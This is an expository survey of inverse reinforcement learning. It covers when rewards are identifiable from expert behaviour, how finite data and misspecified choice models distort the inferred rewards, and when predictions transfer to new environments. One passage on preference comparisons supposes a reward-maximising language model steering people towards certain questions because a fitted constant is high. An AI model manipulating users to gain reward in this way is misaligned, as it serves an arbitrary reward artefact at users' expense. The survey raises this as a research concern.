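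In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment where even the best policy for the learner's current beliefs is expected to lose the most reward, compared with a policy chosen knowing the true reward. They argue against targeting uncertainty alone, because some of it will never affect what the learner should do. In a maze task with three goals and several patches of lava, two demonstrations in each of three well-chosen mazes were enough to find all the goals. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes also missed some goals, partly because the walls sometimes made the task impossible.

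They then tried harder simulated tasks, with a continuous maze and three bodies whose shape and gravity could change. Each method had 50 demonstrations. The scores below are averages over 10 environments in which the learner had never seen the expert, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the behaviour |
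|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Using several environments helped on every task, but choosing them carefully gave a clear benefit on only two. On Swimmer, where the expert's behaviour happened to work well in all the environments, simply copying it beat every method that learned a reward.

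Villin and colleagues give the first guarantees for this kind of choice with entropy-regularised experts. Their method measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward, then picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward still poorly known. The proof requires a warm-up first, in which the learner tries all the environments in turn. After the warm-up, the loss falls at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available, so redundant ones do little harm.

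In tests with 100 random mazes, the version without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance of taking the mazes in turn with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. These mazes are informative, though Kleine Buening and colleagues regard them as useless. An entropy-regularised expert chooses all its actions equally often in them, which shows that the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

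Active choice helped more when some of the available environments were much more alike than others. When ten random environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, the worst loss in 1,000 new environments was 0.029 with active choice, 0.032 when the learner used the environments in turn, and 0.182 with a single environment. When some of the ten were much more alike than others, active choice reduced the worst loss from 0.196 to 0.126, while the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues gave 0.165. The expert in all these tests was a program that followed the assumed model exactly.

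*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did involve people, who gave comparisons instead of demonstrations. The program generates hypothetical changes to an environment, such as a different surface on a road, and finds two routes that would appeal to people with different preferences. The person then chooses the route they prefer. Nobody has to build the environment, because a picture of it is enough.

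In their study, 25 people answered six such questions per task. For a robot carrying coffee over a table, the median correlation between the inferred and intended rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for random routes in randomly changed environments. For a delivery robot, the figures were 0.78 and 0.57. Only the difference for the delivery robot was statistically significant. Participants also found the designed questions less demanding. Tung and colleagues had told them which preference to express, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that the inferred rewards could be checked against a known answer. People's own preferences are probably more complicated, and may not fit a weighted sum of four or five features.

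## How accurately can an identified reward be estimated from finite data?

The rank condition shows whether perfect data would determine the reward. Real data are finite, so an observer knows each expert's choice probabilities only approximately. How much this matters depends on whether the problem meets Hadamard's third requirement, that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

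### Two runners who are nearly alike

In the two-state example, the first runner has p = 1 and the second has a lower p. With ρ for the second runner, the log-odds of running are L₁ = y + γx and L₂ = y + γρx, so

x = (L₁ − L₂) / (γ(1 − ρ))

Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in L₁ − L₂. With γ = 1/2 and p = 3/4, the divisor is 1/4, so errors grow by a factor of 4. With p = 0.99, the divisor is 1/100, so errors grow by a factor of 100.

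Suppose the observer has 10,000 choices from each runner. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is 1/√(nq(1 − q)) for log-odds estimated from n choices, where q is the probability of running. That comes to between 0.02 and 0.023 for these runners. The true reward is (2.20, 0) in both columns:

| | Second runner has p = 3/4 | Second runner has p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Second runner's share of runs | 63.4% | 74.6% |
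| Standard error of x | 0.12 | 3.3 |
| Standard error of y | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Choices per runner for a standard error of 0.12 in x | 10,000 | About 6.9 million |

Both pairs pass the rank condition. But a 95 per cent interval for x runs from about 1.95 to 2.44 with the first pair and from about −4.2 to 8.6 with the second, so the observer can't tell from the second pair whether the runners want to be fit.

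The errors in x and y are closely linked because the first runner's record still determines y + x/2 to within about 0.02. If the estimate of x is too high by 3, the estimate of y will be too low by about 1.5. The estimated reward therefore varies along the same line of rewards that fit a single expert's choices equally well, and 10,000 choices from a nearly identical second runner do little to reduce that variation.

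Two discount factors that are close together also amplify errors. With p = 1 for both runners, discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94 multiply errors in L₁ − L₂ by 100, while 0.95 and 0.25 multiply them by 1.4.

### Singular values

Larger problems have no single divisor, but Cao and colleagues point to a number from the singular values of the matrix in the two-expert equations that plays the same role.

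That matrix turns the two experts' values into the differences between their log-probabilities. For lists of values whose squares add up to 1, the largest singular value is the greatest possible length of the resulting list of differences, and the smallest is the least. Each remaining independent direction has a singular value between these two. To infer the values from behaviour, the observer reverses this process, which divides the error in each direction by its singular value. Errors therefore become large in directions that have little effect on behaviour.

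One singular value is always zero because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. Cao and colleagues therefore measure stability by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. A smaller ratio means the problem is better conditioned.

For the runners with p = 1 and p = 3/4, the singular values are 2.14, 1, 0.23 and 0, so the largest is about 9 times the smallest nonzero one. If the second runner has p = 0.99 instead, the values are 2.23, 1, 0.009 and 0, and the ratio is about 249. In both cases the weakest direction, apart from the constant, is roughly to raise x by 1 and lower y by 1/2. This change doesn't affect the first runner's behaviour. It lowers the second runner's share of runs from 63.4 to 57.4 per cent if p = 3/4, but only from 74.6 to 74.4 per cent if p = 0.99. With 10,000 choices, a change of 0.2 percentage points is less than half the standard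 error.

Cao and colleagues say only that the ratio should not be too large. No single cut-off would suit every problem, because an observer with more data can tolerate a larger ratio. They add that similar reasoning applies to their other uniqueness results. For example, the one-expert formula for a runner who is indifferent to running itself, x = L/(γρ), multiplies errors in L by 2 when p = 1 and by 100 when p = 0.51.

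The ratio describes the environments, not the errors that go into the equations. Those errors are largest for rare actions. The entropy-regularised car owner services a sound car only 0.6 per cent of the time, so after 10,000 months with a sound car the standard error of the log-odds is 0.13. For a worn car, where the choice is closer, it is 0.02. The errors grow much larger as experts become less random. With a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1, the runner with p = 1 would rest about one day in 59,000. A record of 10,000 days would probably contain no rest days, in which case the estimated log-odds would be infinite.

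### When the transition probabilities are estimates too

An observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities as well. This can make two identical environments look slightly different and so pass the rank condition by mistake. Theorem 8 of Rolland and colleagues guards against this. Suppose that every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one (measured by the largest singular value of their difference). The observer builds the two-expert matrix from the estimates and finds its second-smallest singular value, σ. The true matrix is sure to pass the rank condition if

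σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

Rolland and colleagues write "eigenvalue", but the matrix usually isn't square, so σ has to be a singular value. The test works because changing a matrix by some amount can't move any of its singular values by more than that amount. The right side is the most that the errors could change the two-expert matrix, so if σ is larger, errors alone can't have made it nonzero.

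In the two-state example, the condition reduces to σ > ε, and an error in p adds twice its size to ε. With estimates of p = 1 and p = 0.99, the observer therefore has to know both to within about 0.0045. This threshold is close to the best possible, because if both estimates were off by 0.005, p could be 0.995 for both runners and their environments would be identical.

The estimates also fail the test in the earlier example, where the observer mistakenly believes that the second of two identical runners has p = 0.999 instead of 1. Here σ is about 0.0009 and ε is at least 0.002, so the observer can't conclude that the reward is identifiable. Failing the test doesn't show that the reward is unidentifiable, because better estimates might still pass.

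Theorem 9 gives the amount of data needed. With probability greater than 1 − δ, the error in every estimated transition matrix is at most

|S| √(log(|S||A|/δ) / (2N)) + 2(|S| + 1) log(|S||A|/δ) / (3N)

Halving the error takes about four times as many samples of each action in each state. At 95 per cent confidence per environment, the observer needs about 230 samples of each action in each state for the runners with p = 1 and p = 3/4. If the second runner has p = 0.99 instead, the number rises to about 110,000. Rolland and colleagues have in mind a simulator that can sample any action on request, whereas a real expert's record may contain very few examples of a rare action.

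Neither theorem limits the error in the estimated reward. Even if the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly (ε = 0), the standard error of x for the second pair is still 3.3. Errors in the transition probabilities also distort the reward directly. Suppose the second runner's true p is 0.99 and the observer estimates 0.993, knowing that this is accurate to within 0.003 and that the first runner's p is exactly 1. The test passes, with σ at 0.0063 and ε at 0.006. But even with perfect data on both runners' choices, the observer would infer (3.14, −0.47) and conclude that the runners dislike running.

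### Learning a representative quickly

Several recent papers report much faster learning, but some of them estimate something other than the expert's own reward. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study one entropy-regularised expert in one environment. From all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, they pick the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. They call this the canonical least-squares reward, and say that it only represents the rewards that fit and may not be the expert's own.

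Their method first estimates the policy and takes its logarithm, which gives the myopic reward. It then removes as much of this reward as shaping terms can account for. This second step is an orthogonal projection, which never makes a vector longer, so it can't magnify the errors from the first step. Two-expert methods don't have this protection because they have to find the true shaping term, whereas this method sets it by a fixed rule.

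When a limited number of parameters describes the possible policies, the squared error of the least-squares reward falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of observed choices. Belomestny and colleagues assume that

- the observer knows the discount factor and the temperature,
- every policy under consideration gives every action at least some minimum probability, and
- the expert's state soon becomes almost independent of where it started.

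If no policy under consideration matches the expert's, some error remains however large N becomes.

For continuous states, the squared error falls as N to the power −2β/(2β + d), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of state variables and β measures how smoothly Q varies. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data for one state variable and 16 times as much for twelve. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a better power of N, even when the shaping term is already known, so the slow part of the estimation is learning the policy.

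These rates apply when the calculation uses the exact transition probabilities. When it approximates them, the bound multiplies the approximation error by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 1/2 and 38 when γ = 0.95.

For the runner with p = 1, the least-squares reward is (0.44, 0.88), the same as the smallest-norm reward from earlier. The next table compares it with the two-expert estimates and the economists' normalisation. Each expert again supplies 10,000 choices, and the true x is 2.20.

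| What the observer uses | Value that estimates of x centre on | Standard error of x |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, p = 1 and p = 3/4 | 2.20 | 0.12 |
| Two experts, p = 1 and p = 0.99 | 2.20 | 3.3 |
| One expert and the least-squares rule | 0.44 | 0.009 |
| One expert and a reward of zero for aiming at B | 0 | 0 |

The least-squares estimate is very precise but lies about 190 standard errors from the truth. Even so, its error of 1.76 is smaller than the typical error from the nearly identical pair until there are about 34,000 choices per runner, after which the pair is more accurate on average.

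An observer can combine the two approaches by adding a preference for small rewards to the two-expert equations. Under the earlier prior, x and y each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With this prior and with p = 1 and p = 0.99, the estimate of x averages about 0.56 after 10,000 choices per runner, 1.20 after 100,000 and 1.99 after a million. The estimate depends mostly on the prior at first, but the data matter more as choices accumulate.

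### Errors weighted by their effect on behaviour

Other results do aim to recover the expert's own reward, but measure the error leniently. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an observer who has n independent recordings of one expert doing a task of fixed length. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, as does the excess mismatch between the expert's behaviour and the behaviour that the learned reward produces. Earlier guarantees for the mismatch had only reached 1/√n.

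These results assume that the data identify the reward weights. They weight each error by how strongly behaviour responds to it, using the Hessian (curvature) of the function that the method minimises. The ordinary squared error can be larger by a factor of 1/λ⋆, where λ⋆ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The results also require more recordings as λ⋆ shrinks.

The same kind of weighting would hide the difficulty with the runners at p = 1 and p = 0.99. Suppose their true reward is that of someone who only wants to be fit, (2.20, 0), but the observer infers that of someone who hates running, (4.39, −1.10). The ordinary squared error is about 6. But the mistake changes only the predicted share of runs for the runner at p = 0.99, from 74.6 to 74.2 per cent, so the weighted squared error is less than 0.0001 per choice.

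Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the 1/n rate is the best possible when transitions are deterministic and the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features. Even an observer who knew the weights to within a small neighbourhood couldn't improve on this rate. When transitions are random, their method may use the data less efficiently. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood might do better, but that problem can have local optima that aren't the best fit. They leave open whether any practical method achieves the best accuracy.

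Villin and colleagues obtain a similar rate with several environments. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the greatest loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments falls roughly as 1/(nm). Their proof surrounds the estimate with an ellipsoid that is likely to contain the identifiable part of the reward. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the demonstrations determine well and wide in the others. An error in a wide direction causes little loss in the available environments if none of them depends much on that direction.

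Poor conditioning still affects the method's warm-up phase. The bound on its length is inversely proportional to the information that one pass through the environments gives about the least-known direction. The bound also depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues couldn't calculate the required length for their experiments and used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up.

### Confidence intervals for particular questions

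Often an observer needs only one number that depends on the reward, such as the difference in value between two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to estimate such numbers with valid confidence intervals while using flexible machine-learning methods to estimate the policy and the transitions. The estimates from those methods can be biased and can improve slowly with more data. Putting them directly into a formula would bias the final estimate too, so they add a correction based on how much each observation should change it.

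After the correction, the remaining error depends mostly on products and squares of the errors in the intermediate estimates. If each of these errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of independent recordings, the error in the final estimate shrinks as 1/√n. The method is also efficient, meaning its large-sample variance is as small as the assumptions allow. Those assumptions include a known discount factor, entropy-regularised choice and a minimum probability for every action.

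In simulations with 10,000 recordings, the correction reduced the bias in the value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 97 per cent of runs. For the value of an agent who adapts to a smaller set of actions, the bias fell from 0.064 to 0.009. The intervals contained that value in 94 per cent of runs, but in only 90 per cent with 2,500 recordings.

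They also returned to an older study of employed people who fell ill and chose each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The data covered 731 illnesses. Van der Laan and colleagues estimated what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. To estimate rewards as well, they set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero in every state. The brackets contain 95 per cent intervals:

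| | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in discounted number of visits | −0.225 (−0.251 to −0.198) | −0.232 (−0.263 to −0.200) |
| Reward for staying home and seeing a doctor on the first day | −1.56 (−1.99 to −1.13) | −0.40 (−1.29 to 0.48) |

The predicted fall in visits is almost the same for both discount factors, but the estimated reward changes so much that the second estimate lies well outside the first interval. The intervals account for the limited number of illnesses, but not for errors in the assumed discount factor or the assumed zero reward.

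## Must the reward be identified to predict behaviour in a new environment?

An observer can predict behaviour in a new environment without knowing the reward, as long as every reward that fits the observations leads to the same behaviour there. Suppose the observer has watched only the runner with p = 3/4 in the two-state example. They know that y + x/4 is 0.55, but not whether the runner wants to be fit or just likes running. In the world where fitness lasts, the log-odds of running are also y + x/4, so the observer can predict that the runner will run just as often there.

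If p rises to 1 instead, the log-odds become y + x/2 and the prediction depends on the motive. Someone who runs only to be fit would go from running 63.4 per cent of the time to 75 per cent, while someone who runs only for pleasure would stay at 63.4 per cent.

With two states, either an expert's behaviour in the first environment is enough to predict behaviour in the second perfectly, or observing an expert in the second as well would identify the whole reward. In larger problems, part of the reward can remain unidentified without affecting a particular prediction.

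### When a third expert would add nothing

Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits experts in the first two leads to optimal behaviour in the third. Their Theorem 11 gives the exact test:

rank of the two-expert matrix = rank of the three-expert matrix − |S|

A third expert adds |S| new unknowns, the values of the states in the third environment. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations are only enough to find those values, and the third expert's behaviour adds no information about the reward. If the rank rises by more, the third expert would rule out some rewards that fit the other two, and at least one of the rewards ruled out gives the wrong policy in the third environment.

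Any reward that fits both observed experts differs from the true reward by a term that is potential shaping in both their environments. If the ranks pass the test, this term is also potential shaping in the third environment, so it can't change behaviour there.

A simple example is the runners with p = 1 and p = 3/4 whose states also include sunny or rainy weather. There are four states, and identifying the reward would require a two-expert matrix of rank 7. The next table adds different third environments, including one for the student who trains and studies.

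| Observed experts | Third environment | Rank with two experts | Rank with three, minus 4 | Safe to predict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runners | Any p, discount factor and climate | 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Yes |
| Two runners | Running brings out the sun | 6 | 11 − 4 = 7 | No |
| Student, when both choices always work and when training is unreliable | Studying is unreliable | 6 | 11 − 4 = 7 | No |

In the first two rows, the observer can't tell that the runners like sunshine, but this liking affects their behaviour only in the second. In the last row, the observer doesn't know whether the student wants to be prepared or likes studying, and the student's motive affects how often they will study when studying works less well.

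### Predicting for a more or less patient agent

Suppose the observer watches two experts in the same environment who differ only in their discount factors. Corollary 12 of Rolland and colleagues shows that the observer can predict behaviour at every other discount factor, even if the reward is not identifiable, as long as one action commutes with all the others. Two actions commute when taking them in either order gives the same chances of ending up in each state.

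The proof uses the fact that the matrix for a new discount factor is a weighted sum of the matrices for the two observed ones:

I − γ₃T(a) = α(I − γ₁T(a)) + (1 − α)(I − γ₂T(a)), where α = (γ₃ − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂)

The commuting action determines which potential would hide the unknown part of the reward at γ₃. The same potential works for the other actions because this action commutes with them.

The grid whose edges wrap round meets the condition, since going right and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then right. The agent's behaviour at two discount factors can't reveal a liking for black cells there, but that liking won't affect its behaviour at a third discount factor either. If walls were then put round the grid, the liking could affect behaviour, and the prediction could fail.

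Rolland and colleagues also give an example with three states and two actions that don't commute. The two-expert matrix has rank 4 and the three-expert matrix has rank 8, so the test compares 4 with 8 − 3 = 5 and fails. A rank of 8 is the rank needed to identify the reward from three experts in a problem with three states. In this environment, any three discount factors therefore identify the reward, but no two are enough to identify it or to predict behaviour safely at a third.

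Commuting is sufficient but not necessary for predicting behaviour at a new discount factor. Rolland and colleagues could still predict it in a walled grid, where moves do not quite commute at the edges.

### The windy grid

An experiment by Rolland and colleagues most clearly demonstrates that behaviour can be predicted without identifying the reward. The agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid, and at each step wind from one of four directions, drawn at random, pushes it one cell further. There are 400 states, each combining the agent's cell with a wind direction. The experts all have the same reward, but the probabilities of the four winds differ between them.

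As with the runners' weather, no number of experts identified the whole reward. Each added expert narrowed it down until there were four, and further experts made no difference. With four or more experts, the environments passed the test of Theorem 11 for unseen wind probabilities. Rolland and colleagues then trained an agent under a new set of winds, using the reward inferred from four experts, and it learned the right policy even though the inferred reward was wrong.

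They conjecture that four experts are enough because there are four wind directions, and a short argument supports this. An expert's expected later value is an average over the four winds, weighted by their probabilities. If four experts have linearly independent sets of probabilities, any other set is a weighted sum of theirs, possibly with negative weights. In a walled grid, an undetected change to the reward must come from the same potential in all four environments, up to a constant. The change therefore also goes undetected under every other set of wind probabilities. By this argument, eight wind directions would require eight experts.

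This success covers new winds only. All the experts moved over the same ground, so the inferred reward might give wrong predictions if the ground became slippery.

### Matching the data to the use

Skalse and colleagues generalise this idea to other kinds of data and other uses of a reward. They work out which changes to the reward would go undetected in each kind of data, even with unlimited observations, and which changes would make no difference to each use. The data are sufficient for a use if every undetected change makes no difference to it.

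Their results for a single environment include the following, leaving aside anything that the agent can't reach:

| Data | Changes to the reward that go undetected |
|---|---|
| An entropy-regularised expert's policy | Potential shaping |
| A strict expert's policy, showing every best action | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, if the potential is the same in every starting state |
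| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same shaping, and multiplying every reward by a positive number |

If the aim is to find an optimal policy in the same environment, a change to the reward doesn't matter as long as the same actions remain optimal. Potential shaping is such a change, so demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert are sufficient, as are noisy comparisons.

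Error-free comparisons between trajectories may not be enough to predict behaviour in a new environment, because they give only the order of the trajectories. For example, if we know that a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we still can't tell whether they would swap the coffee for an even chance of tea or water. When comparisons are noisy, an observer can infer how far apart two trajectories are in value from the rate of mistakes, provided the observer knows how that rate depends on the difference in value.

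Potential shaping usually affects predictions in another environment, and demonstrations from one environment are no longer sufficient, though comparisons between histories sometimes are. If an observer asks the runner with p = 3/4 to compare two histories that differ only in whether yesterday's run made the runner fit, the answers reveal x, which this runner's own behaviour can't separate from y. With p = 1 every run works, so no such pair exists. If every history also starts from being unfit, each run adds y + x/2, discounted to the day of the run, and the observer learns the same single number as from a demonstration.

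Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. They suggest using data from several environments, because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, which makes predictions in new environments harder. An expert's behaviour in one environment then does not show how an action's reward varies with its outcome, because the reward affects the choice only through its average over outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change, a reward that fits perfectly in the old environment can give that action any average reward in the new one.

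Suppose the runner values being fit at 2.20 and also gets a reward of 1 from a run that makes them fit and −3 from one that doesn't. If a run makes the runner fit with probability p = 3/4, these extra rewards average zero, so the runner behaves just like one who runs only to be fit. If p = 1, every run gives an extra reward of 1, and the share of runs is 89 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the runner who runs only to be fit.

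This also undermines the two-expert method, which assumes that r(s,a) is the same in both environments. Applied to the shares of 89 and 63.4 per cent, the two-expert formula gives x = 6.20 and y = −1. This reward fits both records perfectly, and the observer would conclude from it that the runner dislikes running.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

People who train language models often ask others to choose between two answers to the same prompt, then fit a reward to the choices. The formula that Skalse and colleagues use for noisy comparisons, applied to a prompt q and two answers a₁ and a₂ on a scale where the noise is 1, becomes

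P(a₁ preferred) = exp(r(q,a₁)) / [exp(r(q,a₁)) + exp(r(q,a₂))]

If we add the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt q, it cancels when we compare those answers. The number can differ between prompts, so these comparisons leave one constant undetermined per prompt. The prompt is the starting state, and the observer never compares trajectories with different starting states.

Suppose two answers to a question about cooking have rewards of 3 and 1, and two answers to a question about law have rewards of 2 and 0. In both pairs, people choose the better answer 88 per cent of the time. Rewards of 7 and 5 for the law answers would fit these choices equally well.

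The constants are harmless if the reward is used only to pick the best answer to each prompt. They matter if someone discards every answer with a reward below 2.5, since that removes both legal answers under the first set of rewards and neither under the second. They also matter in a long conversation, where an answer can influence what the person asks next. As with the machine that could choose the weather, a system trained to collect as much reward as possible might steer people towards legal questions just because the fitted constant for those questions happened to be high.

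Asking people to compare whole conversations that begin with different prompts would help determine the constants. In terms of the table above, the potential would then have to be the same in every starting state.

### Environments that are nearly alike

An observer who needs only a roughly correct prediction can manage with even less. Take the three motives that fit a runner who runs 75 per cent of the time at p = 1, and see what each implies if runs become less reliable:

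| New p | Runs for pleasure | Runs only to be fit | Hates running but wants to be fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 75.0% | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| 0.9 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 65.9% |
| 0.75 | 75.0% | 63.4% | 50.0% |

At p = 0.99, the predictions differ by less than one percentage point, so the observer can ignore the motive. Predictions transfer well between two nearly identical environments, even though observing behaviour in both does little to identify the reward.

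Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how alike two environments are by the angles between the spaces of shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged in each. If all the angles are zero, the spaces are the same and any reward that fits in one environment also works in the other. Their Theorem 3.11 says that an agent trained in a new environment, on a reward learned from one expert, loses at most

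(2/η) × max{2ε/σ, D² sin²θ}

Here ε is how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour under the learned reward, D is the largest distance between any two rewards under consideration, and θ is the largest angle between the two spaces. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and the kind of randomness in the expert's choices. More data can reduce ε, but not the second term. That term depends on the square of sin θ, so halving a small angle cuts the term to about a quarter.

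Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had earlier proved that predicting behaviour exactly in every small variation on the old environment requires identifying the reward up to a constant. Without identification, an observer can therefore predict behaviour only for particular kinds of change, such as new winds, or by accepting some error.

For two experts, a proven bound of ε/[ησ sin²(θ₂/2)] holds in every new environment, where θ₂ is the second-smallest angle between the two experts' spaces. The smallest angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The rank condition only requires θ₂ to be above zero, but the bound is too large to be useful when θ₂ is tiny.

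In one example, the rank condition holds and prediction still fails. One of the two states gives a reward of 1 per step. Actions have no effect in the first expert's environment and almost none in the second's, so the opposite reward fits both experts' behaviour nearly perfectly. In a new environment where actions do matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward loses about 4.8, the reward from almost five steps in the good state.

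The constants in these bounds are very large. For two entropy-regularised experts, the multiplier on ε grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. In our two-state example with γ = 1/2, it exceeds 700,000, even if the observer knows that all rewards lie within a range of 2.20. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case guarantees. In their simulations, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The learned reward worked better under a south wind when the experts' winds were strong enough to make their environments clearly different.

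### Which predictions survive a wrong normalisation?

Economists face the same question when they fix the reward of one action in each state and then predict the effects of a new policy. They call these predictions counterfactuals. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showed that some counterfactuals are identifiable even when the reward is not.

Choosing the wrong normalisation for an entropy-regularised expert's reward adds a shaping term to it. Predictions about a policy change are safe if that term is still potential shaping after the change. This holds if the policy change adds a known amount to some of the rewards, like a fixed subsidy, because the environment stays the same. It also holds if the policy change removes an option, because the shaping terms for the remaining options do not change. It usually fails if the policy change affects the transition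 probabilities or multiplies only part of the reward.

The next table shows this for the runner with p = 1. The true reward is (2.20, 0), but an economist who sets the reward for resting to zero in both states infers (0, 1.10).

| Change | True share of runs | Economist's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| A payment worth 1 for every run | 89% | 89% |
| Being fit becomes twice as valuable | 90% | 75% |
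| Runs work only three times in four | 63.4% | 75% |

The economist is also right about how much better off the payment makes the runner, because the shaping term cancels in the before-and-after comparison.

The two models of American farmland follow the same pattern, agreeing about crop returns but not about replanting costs.

When a prediction depends on the normalisation, an economist can report a range instead of choosing one reward. For example, suppose we assume only that the runner dislikes neither being fit nor running. The rewards consistent with the observed behaviour then range from (2.20, 0) to (0, 1.10), and the predicted share of runs at p = 3/4 lies between 63.4 and 75 per cent. The true share lies in this range if the assumption is right.

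### The error that more demonstrations cannot remove

The newest guarantee, from Villin and colleagues, combines limited data with limited identifiability. It covers entropy-regularised experts whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in any new environment is at most of the order of

d⋆d/(nm) + gB²

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations. In it, d is the number of independent directions of the reward that the available environments reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that allows for noise in the demonstrations. B is the largest size that the weights can have. The number g measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in the new environment would respond to the parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. If it wouldn't respond at all, g is zero and the second term disappears,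 which is the case that Theorem 11 describes for perfect data.

Only a better set of environments can reduce the second term. Villin and colleagues also describe a result by Hao and colleagues (2026) for a single source environment and a given target. This result requires the data to cover the situations an agent would meet in the target.

The second term can be large enough to make learning a reward worse than copying the expert. Villin and colleagues also tried copying methods in their tests with ten training environments. The table gives the worst loss in new environments, both when the training environments differed to a similar degree and when some were much more alike than others.

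| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Behaviour copied from several environments | 0.049 | 0.245 |
| Reward learned from several, chosen actively after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |

With one expert environment, the learner that inferred a reward did worse than the one that copied the expert. The inferred reward fitted the expert's behaviour in that environment, but part of the reward was arbitrary, and the agent trained on it pursued that part wherever the new environment allowed.

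## What if the experts do not choose as the model assumes?

The uniqueness theorems apply to experts who share one reward and choose by the entropy-regularised formula. The observer must know each expert's temperature and discount factor, and the experts must know the true transition probabilities of their own environments. The table shows what happens in the two-state example when one of these assumptions is false. The first runner has p = 1 and a reward of (2.20, 0). The second has p = 3/4 and, except in the last row, the same reward. The observer believes that every assumption holds.

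| What is different about the second runner | Second runner's share of runs | Inferred (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | (2.20, 0) |
| A temperature of 1.2 instead of 1 | 61.2% | (2.56, −0.18) |
| A discount factor of 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 60.8% | (2.64, −0.22) |
| Believes that runs work nine times in ten | 70.7% | (0.88, 0.66) |
| Values being fit half as much | 56.8% | (3.30, −0.55) |

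All these inferred rewards fit both records perfectly, so the observer gets no warning. Neither runner cares about running itself, but the observer concludes that the runners dislike it in three of the four faulty cases and enjoy it in the other.

### Opposite values, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumptions about how people choose. Their "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The observer must infer both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone.

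Every planner has a reversed version, which behaves under any reward as the original would under the negative of that reward. For example, the reverse of a planner that favours the best actions is one that favours the worst. So the reversed planner with the negative of a reward produces the same behaviour as the original planner with the reward itself.

For example, suppose someone has the reward (−2.20, 0), so they hate being fit, but they systematically favour the worse action. They run 75 per cent of the time at p = 1 and 63.4 per cent at p = 3/4, just like the person who wants to be fit, and the two also match at every other p and every discount factor. So no number of environments can tell them apart, although a second environment can separate rewards that differ by potential shaping.

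Armstrong and Mindermann also describe explanations that involve hardly any psychology. An indifferent planner ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway, so the reward can be zero everywhere. A greedy planner looks only at the immediate reward, which is 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other. A second environment can refute the greedy explanation if the reward must stay the same, because someone who ignored the future would not run less often when p fell. But the indifferent explanation always fits, because the planner can have a separate habit for each environment.

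If the observer only wants to predict behaviour, the choice between these explanations doesn't matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about general relativity and a rival theory with identical predictions. But a machine that acts on an inferred reward would help the runner get fit under one explanation and keep them unfit under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, if every reward remains possible, any policy the machine follows will incur at least half the worst possible loss for some reward.

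### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here, for two reasons.

The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, since adding two minus signs turns a program for either into a program for the other. The indifferent and greedy explanations are close to the simplest possible. Applying a planner to its reward produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and the indifferent explanation contains little more than the behaviour and a reward of zero.

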